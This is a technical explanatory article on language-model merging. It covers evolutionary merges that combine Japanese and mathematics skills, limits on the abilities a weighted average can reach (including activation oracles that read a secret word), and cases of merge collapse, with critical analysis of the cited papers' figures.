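The controls best fit the description that a search with labeled problems picked out a mix in which two existing skills worked together. One can also say that merging created the ability, since no parent had it to anything like the same degree.

Merging without search brought little or no improvement. TIES with the default settings from a popular tutorial produced a model that solved fewer than half as many problems as the weakest parent. DARE-TIES without search solved 13 more problems than Abel, a difference that could be due to chance. With the same parents and merging method, the gain therefore ranged from marginal to very large, depending on six numerical settings.

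The merged model's arithmetic and Japanese must have come almost entirely from the parents' weights, because the search set only six numbers, which controlled how strongly each parent's changes counted. It settled on similar mixing weights for all three parents, adding up to nearly 2, and a much higher density for the Japanese model. Akiba and colleagues think the density was high because Shisa Gamma's ancestor had gone through continued pre-training on 100 billion tokens of Japanese text, and DARE is known to damage models with such heavy further training. They also suggest that amplifying the parents' changes works better than interpolating between them. The choice seems to matter little, at least for mathematics, since the merge still solved 50.0% of the problems when they normalized the mixing weights in a later run.

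Fine-tuning WizardMath with a LoRA adapter on the same 1,069 labeled Japanese problems used for the merge raised its score from 18.4% to 43.2%. So few examples probably taught it little new mathematics, and most of the improvement likely came from getting used to working in Japanese. If so, WizardMath was already close to the composed ability. The merge scored higher still. Fine-tuning also lowered WizardMath's average on the general Japanese test from 60.1 to 55.9, while the weight merge reached 70.5, above all its parents. About half of the merge's 4.4-point lead over Shisa Gamma on that test comes from the mathematics problems in it. The comparison with fine-tuning slightly favors the merge, which had three parents' knowledge to work with instead of one.

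A pipeline that translated problems into English, had WizardMath solve them, and translated the solutions back would probably beat the merge on ordinary word problems, given WizardMath's English score. But Akiba and colleagues point to a question the pipeline would get wrong. It is about Setsubun, a Japanese festival on the day before Risshun, the traditional first day of spring. In the question, Risshun was on February 3 last year and is on February 4 this year, and the task is to add up the month and day numbers of both years' Setsubun. The merge correctly worked out February 2 and February 3 and added 2 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 9. Shisa Gamma got last year's date right but put this year's on February 1, then "added" the two dates to get a third date. WizardMath confused Setsubun with Risshun, even when the researchers asked in English, where it answered 11.

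This answer combines a fact from one parent with a calculation from the other, as a composed ability should, but it is a single example that the researchers picked. They also show a failure on a problem about the inner volume of three boxes with thick walls. The merge answered 351 cubic inches in Japanese, while WizardMath, given the English original, correctly answered 72. The merge evidently lost some of its parent's mathematical ability when working in Japanese.

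Their experiment with images is in some ways a cleaner test. They merged Shisa Gamma with the language model inside LLaVA, a system that answers questions about pictures, and left the image-processing parts unchanged. Shisa Gamma can't process images, so any knowledge of Japan in an answer about a photo has to come from combining the two. On 50 questions about Japanese scenes, LLaVA scored 41.1 on a measure of overlap with reference answers, and the merged model scored 51.2. When shown a photo of carp streamers, LLaVA made up a name, while the merged model correctly called them *koinobori*. The merged model also called a green traffic light "blue", as Japanese speakers do.

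Search mattered less here. TIES achieved about half of the gain without search, scoring 46.5, although it had been nearly useless for mathematics. DARE-TIES without search, which had beaten TIES in mathematics, scored 36.0, below LLaVA itself. So merging can produce a composed ability without search, but default settings that work for one pair of parents may fail for another.

Akiba and colleagues report that their merged models inherit the parents' weaknesses and sometimes give logically incoherent answers. They did no instruction tuning or alignment training, so the models may make false statements. The weight merge also scored lower than Shisa Gamma on some tasks, including a Japanese test of logical inference between sentences (65.7 against 72.1). The researchers regard the models as proofs of concept and note that combining diverse models could lead to unexpected behaviors or biases.

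### Other parents and other languages

The result also held with other parents. When Akiba and colleagues replaced WizardMath with Arithmo2, a mathematics model with a less restrictive license, the weight merge solved 52.4% of the test problems. They also merged a Japanese model and a mathematics model with 13 billion weights each. The parents scored 13.2% and 8.0%, and the weight merge scored 31.2%. Even if the parents had never solved the same problem, they would have solved only 21.2% between them, so the merge must have solved at least 25 problems that both parents failed. As with the smaller models, some of those failures may have been correct reasoning in English.

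Akiba and colleagues also tested what happens when some parents have nothing useful to contribute. They added models for languages such as German and Arabic, and one for biomedicine, to the original three. The merge solved 48.4% with four extra models and 40.8% with eight, compared with 50.0% without them. Apparently, the search could filter out a few useless parents but had more difficulty as the number of settings grew.

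*MERGE³* (2025) repeated the experiment in several languages, merging an English mathematics model with a version of Mistral-7B for each language and testing the merge on GSM8K in that language. An answer again counted only if it was correct and in the right language. The merges beat both parents' accuracy by 10–20%. A shortcut for estimating fitness made the search about fifty times more efficient, so it ran on a single consumer graphics card.

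The same work includes a control that Akiba and colleagues lacked. To check whether the search was only adapting one model to the test's format, the researchers merged an Italian model with itself, which gave the search something to adjust but no second skill to add. Performance did not improve. This is good evidence that the second parent matters, but a self-merge also leaves the search very little to optimize, because a weighted average of two identical models is always the same model.

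*Mergenetic* (2025), which presents a software library for evolutionary merging, reports the same 10–20% gain from merging an English mathematics model with a Japanese model. It also describes a merge of Italian, English, German and Dutch models that beat each of them on school science questions, by up to 19%. Crisostomi describes the *MERGE³* experiments again in his thesis. These three works overlap so much in their models and tests that they are better counted as one replication. Like the original work, all three use small models related to Mistral-7B.

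### Finance and mathematics

*Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs* tested composition without an evolutionary search. Its parents were three versions of Llama-3-8B that other groups had trained further, one each on finance, mathematics and Japanese. The researchers merged each version with the base model, merged the two best results with each other, and then added the third. At each stage they tried nine settings and kept the one that scored best on a benchmark of 18 financial tasks.

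To measure success they defined an Outperform Gap for each task i:

OGᵢ = (merged model's score on task i) − (highest score of any parent on task i).

This is a stricter standard than a comparison of average scores. Suppose one parent scores 60 and 20 on two tasks, and the other scores 20 and 60. A merge that scores 50 on both beats each parent's average of 40, but its Outperform Gap is −10 on both tasks because the better parent on each task scored 60. A positive gap therefore means the merge did more than collect its parents' strengths, although it doesn't by itself identify questions that every parent got wrong.

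| Merge | Method | Average score | Mean Outperform Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base and finance | Task arithmetic | 36.50 | +0.11 |
| Base and mathematics | Task arithmetic | 27.43 | +1.80 |
| Finance and mathematics | Task arithmetic | 38.92 | +2.02 |
| Finance and mathematics | TIES | 38.39 | +2.11 |
| Finance, mathematics and Japanese | Task arithmetic | 37.82 | −1.25 |
| Finance, mathematics and Japanese | TIES | 31.56 | −7.53 |

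Before any merging, the finance expert scored 35.89 on average, the Japanese expert 25.29, the base model 24.88 and the mathematics expert 23.85. In the later rows of the table, the "parents" are the merges from the previous stage.

The finance and mathematics merges gained most on tasks that ask for calculations from financial documents, where one would expect a composed ability. But the average gap of about two points is less impressive given that merging the mathematics expert with its own base model, with no second expert, gave a gap of 1.80. The researchers think this merge recovered general knowledge that the expert had lost in training, and some of the gap in the finance and mathematics merge may have a similar cause. The researchers also appear to have chosen the settings on the same benchmark that they report. Some of the tasks are small, and the one with the largest gaps has 200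 questions, so each question is worth half a point.

In the question that the merge solved and both parents failed, a company's "non-marketable equity and other investments" were −$46 million in 2017, and the model had to find the change if the 2018 figure had been $20 million. The right answer is 20 − (−46) = 66, or $66 million. The finance parent's wrong figure of $42 million resembles an entry in the table's row for debt investments, and its final answer of $5 million resembles an entry in a column of year-on-year differences. The finance parent could find the right kind of entry but didn't do the calculation. The merge also made a mistake in its explanation, first describing the −$46 million as a change between 2016 and 2017 and only afterwards treating it as the value for 2017.

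On the next question, the merge combined the two parents' approaches and did worse than either parent. Revenue was $1,114.0 million in 2018 and $1,177.2 million in 2019, and the model had to calculate what the growth would have been if the 2019 figure had been $2,000 million. The mathematics parent correctly answered 79.5%. The finance parent ignored the hypothetical figure and gave the actual growth, about 5.7%. The merge used the hypothetical figure but then scaled up the 2018 revenue by the same factor, 2,000/1,177.2. Scaling both years equally leaves the growth rate unchanged, so this method would have given the finance parent's wrong answer of 5.7%, but the merge also made two arithmetic errors and answered 0.81%.

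Adding the Japanese expert lowered the average score with every method. The loss was about one point with task arithmetic, where the merge still beat the finance expert, and nearly seven points with TIES. A DARE-TIES merge that combined the experts in a different order fell from 33.78 to 24.86, the level of the base model. The researchers suspect interference or redundancy. Most of these tasks also don't need Japanese, so the Japanese expert could add little to a composed ability but could still interfere with the other two skills. The useless parents in Sakana AI's experiment did less damage, probably because the search could reduce each one's contribution separately.

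### Specialist knowledge and model size

The two skills in a merge are often knowledge of a field and the ability to hold a conversation. *Achieving GPT-4o level performance in astronomy* describes AstroSage, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that an academic group had trained on astronomy. It recalled facts well but was weaker in longer conversations and at following instructions about style, probably because the group lacked the resources to do as much fine-tuning as Meta, the maker of Llama. The researchers merged it with Meta's instruction-following version, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The merge followed instructions better and also scored higher on multiple-choice questions about astronomy. The higher score doesn't necessarily mean that it had more knowledge of astronomy, since a model that follows instructions better will also use its knowledge better in a test.

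In *Fine-tuning large language models for domain adaptation*, Lu, Luu and Buehler (2024) report a similar effect in materials science. They used SLERP to merge models trained on the field's literature with general instruction-following models. Merges based on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B could outperform both parents on questions about materials, and the researchers report that the merges had abilities neither parent had. A smaller model with 1.7 billion weights did not show the same effect, so they suggest that size may be a key factor.

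That is possible, but the small model differed from the larger ones in original training as well as size. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) offers further but inconclusive support, citing a study in which larger models generally merged more successfully and the choice of merging method made little difference at scale. Sakana AI's results show that the quality of the parents can outweigh size. Its merge of 13-billion-weight models solved 31.2% of the Japanese problems, against 52.0% for its merge of seven-billion-weight models. Akiba and colleagues attribute the lower score to the larger mathematics parent, which solved 72.3% of GSM8K in English before merging, compared with WizardMath's 83.2%.

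## Abilities that no weighted average of the parents can reach

In a composed ability, each parent supplies one of the skills the merge needs. Some abilities don't seem to divide this way. These superadditive abilities are weak in every separately trained parent but strong in a model trained on all the parents' data together. The strongest evidence that merging can't build such an ability comes from Zhou and Rodolà's experiment with merged activation oracles.

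### Reading a secret word from activations

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, the model's activations. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model that answers questions about these activations in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put a placeholder in the oracle's prompt for each activation vector v, followed by a question. After the oracle's second layer, they add v to the oracle's own activation h at that placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

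h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

An adapter is then trained to give the right answers. Some training questions are yes-or-no classifications, such as whether a movie review is positive. Others ask about a system prompt (the standing instructions given to a chatbot), such as what tone it tells the chatbot to use.

The secret-word test uses models fine-tuned to play Taboo. Each model gives hints about a word, such as "moon", but never says it. The tester tells the model to reveal the word, records its activations on that prompt, and asks the oracle what the secret word is. The oracles never trained on this task or on activations from any fine-tuned model.

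Zhou and Rodolà took two published oracles, one trained only on classification and one only on system prompts, and merged them in several ways. They compared the merged oracles with a joint oracle trained on both kinds of question. They excluded prompts on which the base model alone revealed the word. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights.

| Oracle | Secret words recovered |
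|---|---|
| Either parent | 9.5% or less |
| All merges | 6.2% to 12.6% |
| Joint oracle | 23.7% |

The joint oracle scored higher than the sum of the parents' scores, so it must have found the word on some prompts where both parents failed. The best merge, which weighted the parents equally, retained 53% of the joint oracle's score. It retained 84% of the classification accuracy, after a correction for guessing.

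The joint oracle also had more training data than either parent. Karvonen and colleagues' recipe has 336,000 classification examples and 64,000 about system prompts, and they found that both more data and more varied data improve an oracle. This may explain part of the joint oracle's lead over the parents. If the published oracles followed that recipe, the two parents together saw the same 400,000 examples, so the training data doesn't explain its lead over the merges.

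### How much of the joint update the parents can rebuild

Zhou and Rodolà explain the shortfall by comparing what each training run did to the weights. Let C, Q and J be the task vectors of the classification parent, the system-prompt parent and the joint oracle. The comparison works like this:

1. Find the two numbers α and β that make ‖J − αC − βQ‖² as small as possible. This is an ordinary least-squares fit.
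2. Call the fitted part P = αC + βQ. It is the closest that any weighted sum of the parents' task vectors comes to J.
3. Call the rest the residual, R = J − P. It is at right angles to both C and Q, so ‖J‖² = ‖P‖² + ‖R‖².
4. Divide ‖P‖² by ‖J‖² to get the share of the joint update that the parents can rebuild.

For example, if C = (1, 0, 0), Q = (0, 1, 0) and J = (2, 1, 3), the best fit is α = 2 and β = 1, which leaves R = (0, 0, 3). The share is (4 + 1)/(4 + 1 + 9), or 36%.

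The real share was 37% for Qwen3-8B and 30% for Gemma-2-9B. Giving every adapted weight matrix its own α and β raised it only to 40% and 33%. The parents' task vectors were nearly orthogonal, with cosines of 0.08 and 0.04, so they barely interfere. Zhou and Rodolà conclude that weighted averages can't reach most of the joint update because it points in directions that neither parent moved in.

Some gap between averaging and joint training is expected, because the two match exactly only if each parent takes a single step on all its data. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a test of merging theories on a decision-making encoder, also found a large gap, with joint training retaining 68 points more than a four-way average of specialists in one run and 65 more in another.

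Zhou and Rodolà first added the residual R to the base model without P. R alone recovered none of the secret words on either Qwen or Gemma. They then tested P + γR for values of γ from 0 to 1. On Qwen, accuracy rose from 9.7% to 23.7%, staying within 1.4 points of a straight line. The endpoint was known in advance because P + R is the joint oracle, but the steady rise shows that half of the residual produces about half of the gain.

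The paper gives a cosine of −0.43 between the residual and the classification parent on Qwen. That doesn't fit this account, because a least-squares residual must have a cosine of 0 with both parents. The figure may be for a different residual, such as what is left of J after subtracting the plain sum C + Q.

### Convex hull, affine hull and span

Which weights a merge can reach depends on which coefficients it may use. Adding a third weight to the earlier toy network, in which both parents output 0 but their merge does not, makes the differences visible:

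f(x) = w₁ · (w₂ + w₃) · x.

The base is (0, 0, 0) and the parents are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). A merge with coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ has the weights (λ₁, λ₂, 0) and outputs λ₁λ₂x.

| Set of merges | Rule for the coefficients | Example | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull of the parents | None is negative and they sum to 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.25x |
| Affine hull of the parents | They sum to 1 | (2, −1, 0) | −2x |
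| Span of the task vectors | Any numbers | (1, 1, 0) | x |

With two parents, the convex hull is the segment between them, the affine hull is the line through them, and the span is the plane that contains the base and both parents. No merge on the line multiplies x by more than 0.25, while the simple sum of the task vectors multiplies it by 1. A search restricted to averages would therefore never get above 0.25 in this network, but a search that lets the coefficients sum to more than 1 could.

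Wang and colleagues use these sets to argue that their method, MERGEvolve, can go where other merges can't. They prove five theorems:

- Theorem 1 says that a merge whose coefficients are non-negative and sum to 1 lies in the convex hull of the experts.
- Theorems 2 and 3 concern Model Swarms. Its starting particles are interpolations between experts, so they lie in the convex hull. Each later pull or push adds a multiple of the difference between two particles. The coefficients in a difference sum to zero, so the total stays at 1 and the particles never leave the affine hull. They can leave the convex hull, because the push away from the worst particle has a negative coefficient.
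- Theorem 4 says that MERGEvolve's starting point lies in the convex hull.
- Theorem 5 says that MERGEvolve's random noise can carry the model out of the affine hull.

Wang and colleagues infer from Theorem 1 that ordinary merging is confined to the parents' convex hull, which is too strong. Task arithmetic often uses coefficients that sum to more than 1, as in the Japanese mathematics merge, and this takes the merged model outside the hull. Theorem 4 also doesn't fit the method as they describe it. Their formula for the experts' weights subtracts 1/N from each of N shares that sum to 1, so the weights sum to 0. With ten experts, seven of the weights are negative. The starting point is therefore the base model plus small multiples of the best experts' task vectors, minus small multiples of the others', which in general isn't an average of the experts.

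Theorem 5 is correct but implies little about abilities. A random direction in a space of billions of weights almost certainly points outside any set that ten experts can span, so leaving that set is much easier than finding something useful outside it.

### Is there really a ceiling?

Merging added some ability, since the best merge beat the better parent by at least 3.1 points, or about a third. If both were tested on the 4,265 prompts that Zhou and Rodolà used for the gradual test, that is over 130 more successes. The sampling error is well under a point if the prompts are independent, but many share the same secret word, and picking the best of several merges slightly inflates the result. The paper's claim that "no merge produces it at all" is therefore an overstatement, although the merges got only about halfway to the joint oracle's score.

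The geometric argument is weaker than it looks, because J is only one set of weights that has the ability. In the toy network, suppose joint training arrives at (1, 0, 1), which outputs x. The closest point in the parents' span is (1, 0, 0), which outputs 0. The residual, (0, 0, 1), also outputs 0. Adding back a fraction γ of it gives (1, 0, γ), which outputs γx. As in the oracle experiment, the parents are orthogonal, the residual is useless alone, and the ability returns linearly as the residual is added back. Yet (1, 1, 0) is in the span and has the full ability; the joint run happened to use w₃ where the second parent used w₂.

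*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme form of this in a real language model. The researchers let a seven-billion-weight model change only along 13 directions, which they built from fixed random matrices and the main directions of the existing weights. Reinforcement learning on those 13 numbers raised the model's GSM8K score from 76% to 91%. An ordinary fine-tuning run seems very unlikely to have ended up anywhere near those directions. A small space can therefore contain a large improvement without containing the solution that normal training finds. The result depended on the training method, since supervised training in the same space reached only 83%. The model also probably had most of the ability to begin with.

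Orthogonal task vectors do not by themselves prevent a merge from working. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, trained one Qwen3-8B adapter on easy tasks and one on medium tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model operates simulated apps. The adapters' task vectors had cosines of 0.06 to 0.10, much like the oracles', and their merges scored about the same as a jointly trained model. But there were only 168 test tasks, and the trained models all solved between 12% and 16% of them. Each specialist alone also did as well as the joint model, so there was no superadditive ability that merging could have lost.

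McClendon also calibrated the cosines, using the cosine between random adapters as a floor and the cosine between two checkpoints of one run as a ceiling. Calibration would help with the oracles too, and the natural comparison there is a second joint run with a different random seed. If the first joint update could rebuild only 40% of the second, then rebuilding 37% of a joint update from the parents would not be a sign of a missing ability.

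Testing merges directly gives better evidence than the geometry does, at least for merges with one coefficient per parent. Only two numbers vary, so a reasonably fine sweep that includes coefficients summing to more than 1 should find any large region that works. The space is much larger when every weight matrix has separate coefficients. McClendon adapted 252 matrices in the same base model, which would mean 504 coefficients. Zhou and Rodolà tested the setting closest to J, but they did not search these per-matrix coefficients for the highest secret-word accuracy, as an evolutionary merge would.

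Not all of Zhou and Rodolà's merges were weighted sums, either. TIES leaves the span because it treats each weight differently. Their linear merge, which had the best score (12.6%), may have left it too. *LoRA Soups* (Prabhakar, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses "linear" for merges that combine the adapters' B's and A's separately and so contain cross terms, and "concatenation" for a weighted sum of the products BA. Zhou and Rodolà list a linear merge and a "weighted concatenation sweep" as separate methods, so they may use the words in the same way.

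Secret-word accuracy is also a rough measure of what an oracle can read. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, got 46.6% on a version of the task with activations from a single token. For 19.4% of the items, at least eight of ten sampled answers agreed, and 94.3% of these agreed answers were right. An oracle may also carry the word internally without outputting it. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on models that were hiding a word. These oracles became worse at naming the word, although a simple classifier could still detect it inside them. Some merged oracles may have a similar problem with output, and checking how high they rank the right word would show whether they do.

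Finally, Zhou and Rodolà merged only adapters, and the accuracies come from one pair of parents on one base model. Their experiment is good evidence that simple merges of these two oracles fall far short of joint training, but it doesn't establish that the parents' span lacks the ability, let alone that superadditive abilities in general are out of reach.

### Facts that don't combine

In *Position*, Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) report further evidence of a limit. They trained one adapter on who is married to whom (Zint's spouse is Frosk) and another on where people live (Frosk lives in London). They combined the two, either by averaging them or by choosing between them according to the input, and asked questions such as where Zint's spouse lives. They tested models with 3 billion to 70 billion weights, and accuracy stayed below 10% even when they prompted the models to reason step by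 step. Good results required a third adapter trained directly on the combined question, and even that didn't always help.

They also prove that addition must fail in a simplified network with one layer, where fine-tuning changes only the output matrix. The smallest update that replaces an old answer with a new one is

ΔW = (new − old) φᵀ / ‖φ‖²,

where φ is the activation for the question, and "new" and "old" are vectors with a 1 at the position of that answer. Now give the network the combined question, with activation ψ. Each adapter adds its own (new − old), multiplied by φ·ψ/‖φ‖², which measures how much the combined question resembles the one it was trained on. The first adapter pushes toward "Frosk" and the second toward "London", each in proportion to this overlap. The network outputs a blend of two answers and never looks up where Frosk lives. A deep network has later layers that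 could do the second lookup, so the proof doesn't carry over, but the experiments suggest that merged adapters rarely use them this way.

### Why other merges succeed

Some merges beat all their parents on combined tasks, which may seem to contradict these results. Prabhakar and colleagues provide the most useful comparison, because they also trained a joint model. They merged a mathematics adapter and a programming adapter for Llama-7b, and tested the models on GSM-Hard, a set of 1,319 word problems with large numbers. The models had to answer each problem by writing a short program, which a computer then ran.

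| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Base model | 5.9% |
| Programming adapter | 8.0% |
| Mathematics adapter | 14.2% |
| Joint training on both datasets | 18.8% |
| Merge | 21.1% |

The two adapters improved on the base model by 2.1 and 8.3 points, a total of 10.4. Joint training gained 12.9 points, so the ability was mildly superadditive by this measure. The merge gained even more. If the adapters still solved every problem the base model could, the merge must have solved at least 63 problems that both adapters failed.

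A superadditive ability can therefore still be within reach of a weighted average of the parents. The merge beat joint training partly because the jointly trained model didn't always answer with a program, while the merges did so more than 99% of the time. Prabhakar and colleagues also trained separate coefficients for each layer on a small sample of both datasets, which worked better than a plain average. This training is close to the search that the oracle experiment lacks. In a test with three adapters for different prompt formats, however, every merge did worse than joint training.

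The cases most likely differ in how much a model still has to learn once it has both skills. A model that can reason about a word problem and write Python needs little else to solve the problem in Python, and Llama-7b could already do it occasionally. The parents of the Japanese mathematics merge also had both skills it needed. For the invented couples, however, the base model had no knowledge of the people, and neither adapter had been trained to use the answer from one lookup in another. Chen and colleagues found that combination was easier with familiar names and prompts close to the training format, which fits this explanation.

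But it is hard to apply in advance. For secret-word reading, only the joint oracle's score showed that something was missing. Without that score, one could easily have described it as a composed ability, with one parent detecting properties in activations and another answering open questions about them.

Even a firm ceiling on what a weighted average can reach would apply only to parents that train separately and merge once. *Post-Hoc Merging is Not Enough* (2026) describes merging the models after every round of training, as in federated averaging. From the second round on, each model starts from weights that already include what the others learned, so its updates can fall outside the span of the first round's updates.

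## Merges that fail where every parent succeeds

Merging damages abilities more often than it creates them. In merging collapse, a merged model performs far worse than its parents on tasks they can handle, and often worse than the base model. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) report a severe case in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*. They merged two versions of the open model Qwen2.5-7B, one specialized for mathematics and one for programming. The parents solved 84.4% and 81.8% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, while the merged model solved 22.0%.

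### A mathematics model and a coding model

The table gives percentages for this merge. The last column shows the effect of PRISM, a repair method explained below.

| Test | Base model | Mathematics parent | Coding parent | Plain merge | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.8 | 84.4 | 81.8 | 22.0 | 81.4 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 38.2 | 53.6 | 41.4 | 5.8 | 30.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 56.7 | 34.1 | 59.8 | 13.4 | 51.2 |
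| MBPP (programming) | 63.8 | 56.2 | 68.4 | 27.4 | 62.8 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 74.3 | 60.2 | 69.5 | 55.7 | 74.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 51.4 | 49.2 | 49.0 | 47.0 | 51.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 67.0 | 58.8 | 66.4 | 55.4 | 67.4 |
| WinoGrande (resolving references) | 77.0 | 68.4 | 72.0 | 66.6 | 77.0 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 55.6 | 47.9 | 49.8 | 50.0 | 55.2 |

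The worst losses are in the first four tests, where the model has to write out its answer. On the five multiple-choice tests, the merge averaged 54.9%, only two points below the mathematics parent. A likely reason is that a written solution takes many tokens, and each depends on the ones before it. If each token had a 1% chance of introducing a fatal error, only 37% of 100-token solutions would avoid one.

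The plain merge did even worse with a smaller pair of instruction-tuned parents, each with 1.5 billion weights. It solved 4.6% of the GSM8K problems and none of those in HumanEval or MBPP.

Lee and colleagues also used small coefficients in these merges. They scaled the longer task vector down to the length of the shorter one, averaged the two and halved the result, which gave each parent a coefficient of about 0.25. The 7B merge solved 69.2% of GSM8K problems with coefficients of about 0.15, but only 0.2% with 0.35 and none with 0.5, which is close to the ordinary average of the two parents.

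The merged model combines only the parents' feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and keeps the base model's attention layers, which pass information between tokens. The parents' scores are for complete models, so part of the damage may come from combining merged layers with unmerged ones.

### What the output looks like

Lee and colleagues also ran the programming tests with a chat-style prompt that had already opened a block of Python code. The parents solved 66.5% and 64.6% of HumanEval problems. Merges made with seven methods, including TIES, DARE and SLERP, never solved more than one problem on any test set. They produced runs of zeros, jumbled tokens from several languages, empty code blocks, or repetitions of the prompt.

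Yet the same plain merge had solved 13.4% of HumanEval when the prompt gave it code to complete, so a score of zero doesn't prove that an ability is gone. Even a working parent, the instruction-tuned version of the mathematics model, scored 0.0% on MBPP but 48.8% on HumanEval.

### Seven of twenty-two merges

Lee and colleagues tested 22 merges of two to eight parents from four model families. They called a merge destructive if it averaged more than ten points below the base model on six general tests or had a perplexity above 100. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing among, and the base model's was 8.6. Seven merges were destructive. The other fifteen were harmless, scoring at most one point below the base model.

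| Destructive merge (all based on Qwen2.5) | Base model | Plain merge | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B: Japanese and biomedical | 56.1 | 35.8 | 55.9 |
| 1.5B: mathematics and coding | 56.3 | 37.1 | 55.8 |
| 7B: mathematics and coding | 68.0 | 49.5 | 67.8 |
| 7B: reasoning and coding | 68.1 | 49.7 | 67.7 |
| 7B: mathematics grader and coding | 68.1 | 53.7 | 67.6 |
| 7B: mathematics and finance | 68.1 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
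| 7B: coding and instruction-tuned coding | 68.1 | 39.3 | 39.3 |

All seven failures come from one model family, and five involve its coding models, so seven out of 22 is not an estimate of how often merges fail in general.

"Harmless" is also a low standard, because a merge can meet it without keeping any of its parents' special skills. When the researchers added the ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen as a third parent to the mathematics and coding models, the merge scored 68.6, slightly above the base. But their rule scales every task vector down to the length of the shortest, and the disagreement they measured between the parents implies that the scaled changes were about fifty times smaller than in the two-parent merge. The third parent probably prevented the collapse by keeping the merge almost identical to the base.

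Some harmless merges did gain something. Two related versions of Llama-3.1-8B merged into a model that scored 64.5, against 59.3 for their base.

### Merging eight tasks at once

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, looked for collapse across many tasks. They fine-tuned eight language models on eight tasks from GLUE, a set of tests of English understanding. Then they merged the eight fine-tuned versions of each model with five methods. They measured the loss on each task as

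loss = 1 − (merged model's score) / (score of the parent trained on that task).

| Model | Average loss with linear averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and SLERP | Average loss with DARE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 17–22% | 57% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 22–32% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13–14% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17–26% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19% | 32% |
| T5-Base | 28–32% | 45% |
| T5-Large | 26–34% | 28% |
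| T5-XL | 19–26% | 21% |

They also drew 25 random groups of eight adapters from a public collection for Mistral-7B. In two thirds of the groups, the merged model lost more than 30% on its worst task. Only one merged model stayed within 10% of its parents on every task.

Cao and colleagues conclude that the tasks matter far more than the merging method. They tested whether average losses differed between methods and between tasks. On GLUE, the p-value, the probability of differences at least this large arising by chance, was 0.575 for methods and about 2 × 10⁻³⁶ for tasks. For the adapter groups, it was 0.987 for methods and about 2 × 10⁻⁷ for tasks.

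Scores clearly depend on the task, but the test is weak evidence that the merging method has no effect. DARE did much worse than the other methods on most of the models. The test probably didn't detect this because it counts the large differences between tasks as random noise, which can hide a real difference between methods. With Qwen2.5-7B, DARE scored 0.0% on judging whether reviews are positive, while every other method scored over 94%. Random guessing would score about 50% on this two-choice task, so the DARE merge was most likely giving answers that the grading program couldn't read.

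The losses are also measured against the parents, not the base model, so they don't show whether a merge did worse than its base. Averaging eight parents multiplies each task vector by one eighth, so some loss is to be expected.

On one task, recognizing duplicate questions, the merges seem to have stopped telling duplicates from non-duplicates. The Qwen parents scored 84% to 89%, while most of the merges scored between 62% and 63%. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) reports that 63% of the pairs in this dataset are not duplicates, so a model that always answered "not duplicate" would score about the same.

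### A two-choice task at 12.7%

On WNLI, a GLUE task about pronouns, the largest Qwen parent scored 84.5% and the linear merge scored 12.7%, far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. In one example of the task, a text says that after someone pulled a pin out of a carrot, "it had a hole", and the model must decide whether "The carrot had a hole" follows.

The small test set doesn't explain the result. Hugging Face's *GLUE* dataset card lists 71 validation examples, and the two scores match 60 and 9 correct answers. Someone flipping a coin would get nine or fewer right about four times in 100 billion attempts. The merged model must have used real information about the answers but output the wrong ones.

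WNLI has a history of odd results. *GLUE* warns that WNLI's validation set is adversarial because some statements appear in both the training and validation examples, and a model that memorized the training answer will get the validation example wrong. *Human vs. Muppet* (2019) reports that no system on the GLUE leaderboard had yet beaten a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer, although people did very well. Several papers had suggested that the task was broken.

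Memorization could push a score below chance, but it isn't a very convincing explanation here. The merge got 87% of the examples wrong, so nearly all of them would need a near-duplicate in the training set with a misleading answer. The merge would also have to keep the memorized answers while losing the reading skill that gave the parent its 84.5% score.

Another possible explanation is the way the answers are coded. In Hugging Face's version, 1 means that the statement follows in WNLI, but in three other GLUE tasks in the merge, MNLI, QNLI and RTE, 0 means that it follows. If the models answered with these numbers, the merge may have judged the WNLI examples correctly and reported them in the other tasks' code. One can see what that would imply by reversing every answer:

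| Model | WNLI parent | Linear merge | Linear merge, answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 73.2% | 38.0% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 19.7% | 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 84.5% | 12.7% | 87.3% |

The reversed scores rise with model size, as a real reading ability would, and for the two larger models they are slightly higher than the parents' scores. This fits the coding explanation well but doesn't prove it, because larger models also memorize more. Asking the merged models to answer in words would settle the question. If the explanation is right, the merged models still fail the task, but the cause is their parents' conflicting conventions rather than a lost ability.

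WNLI also accounts for a large part of the average losses. Without it, the average loss of the linear merge falls from 13.7% to 8.8% for the 3B model, from 17.4% to 9.2% for the 7B model, and from 19.0% to 9.6% for the 14B model.

### What goes wrong inside the network

The usual explanation of failed merges is that opposed updates cancel, as changes of +0.6 and −0.4 mostly did in the toy merge described earlier. Lee and colleagues define interference as the mean of the squared changes minus the square of the mean change:

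(0.6² + 0.4²)/2 − 0.1² = 0.26 − 0.01 = 0.25.

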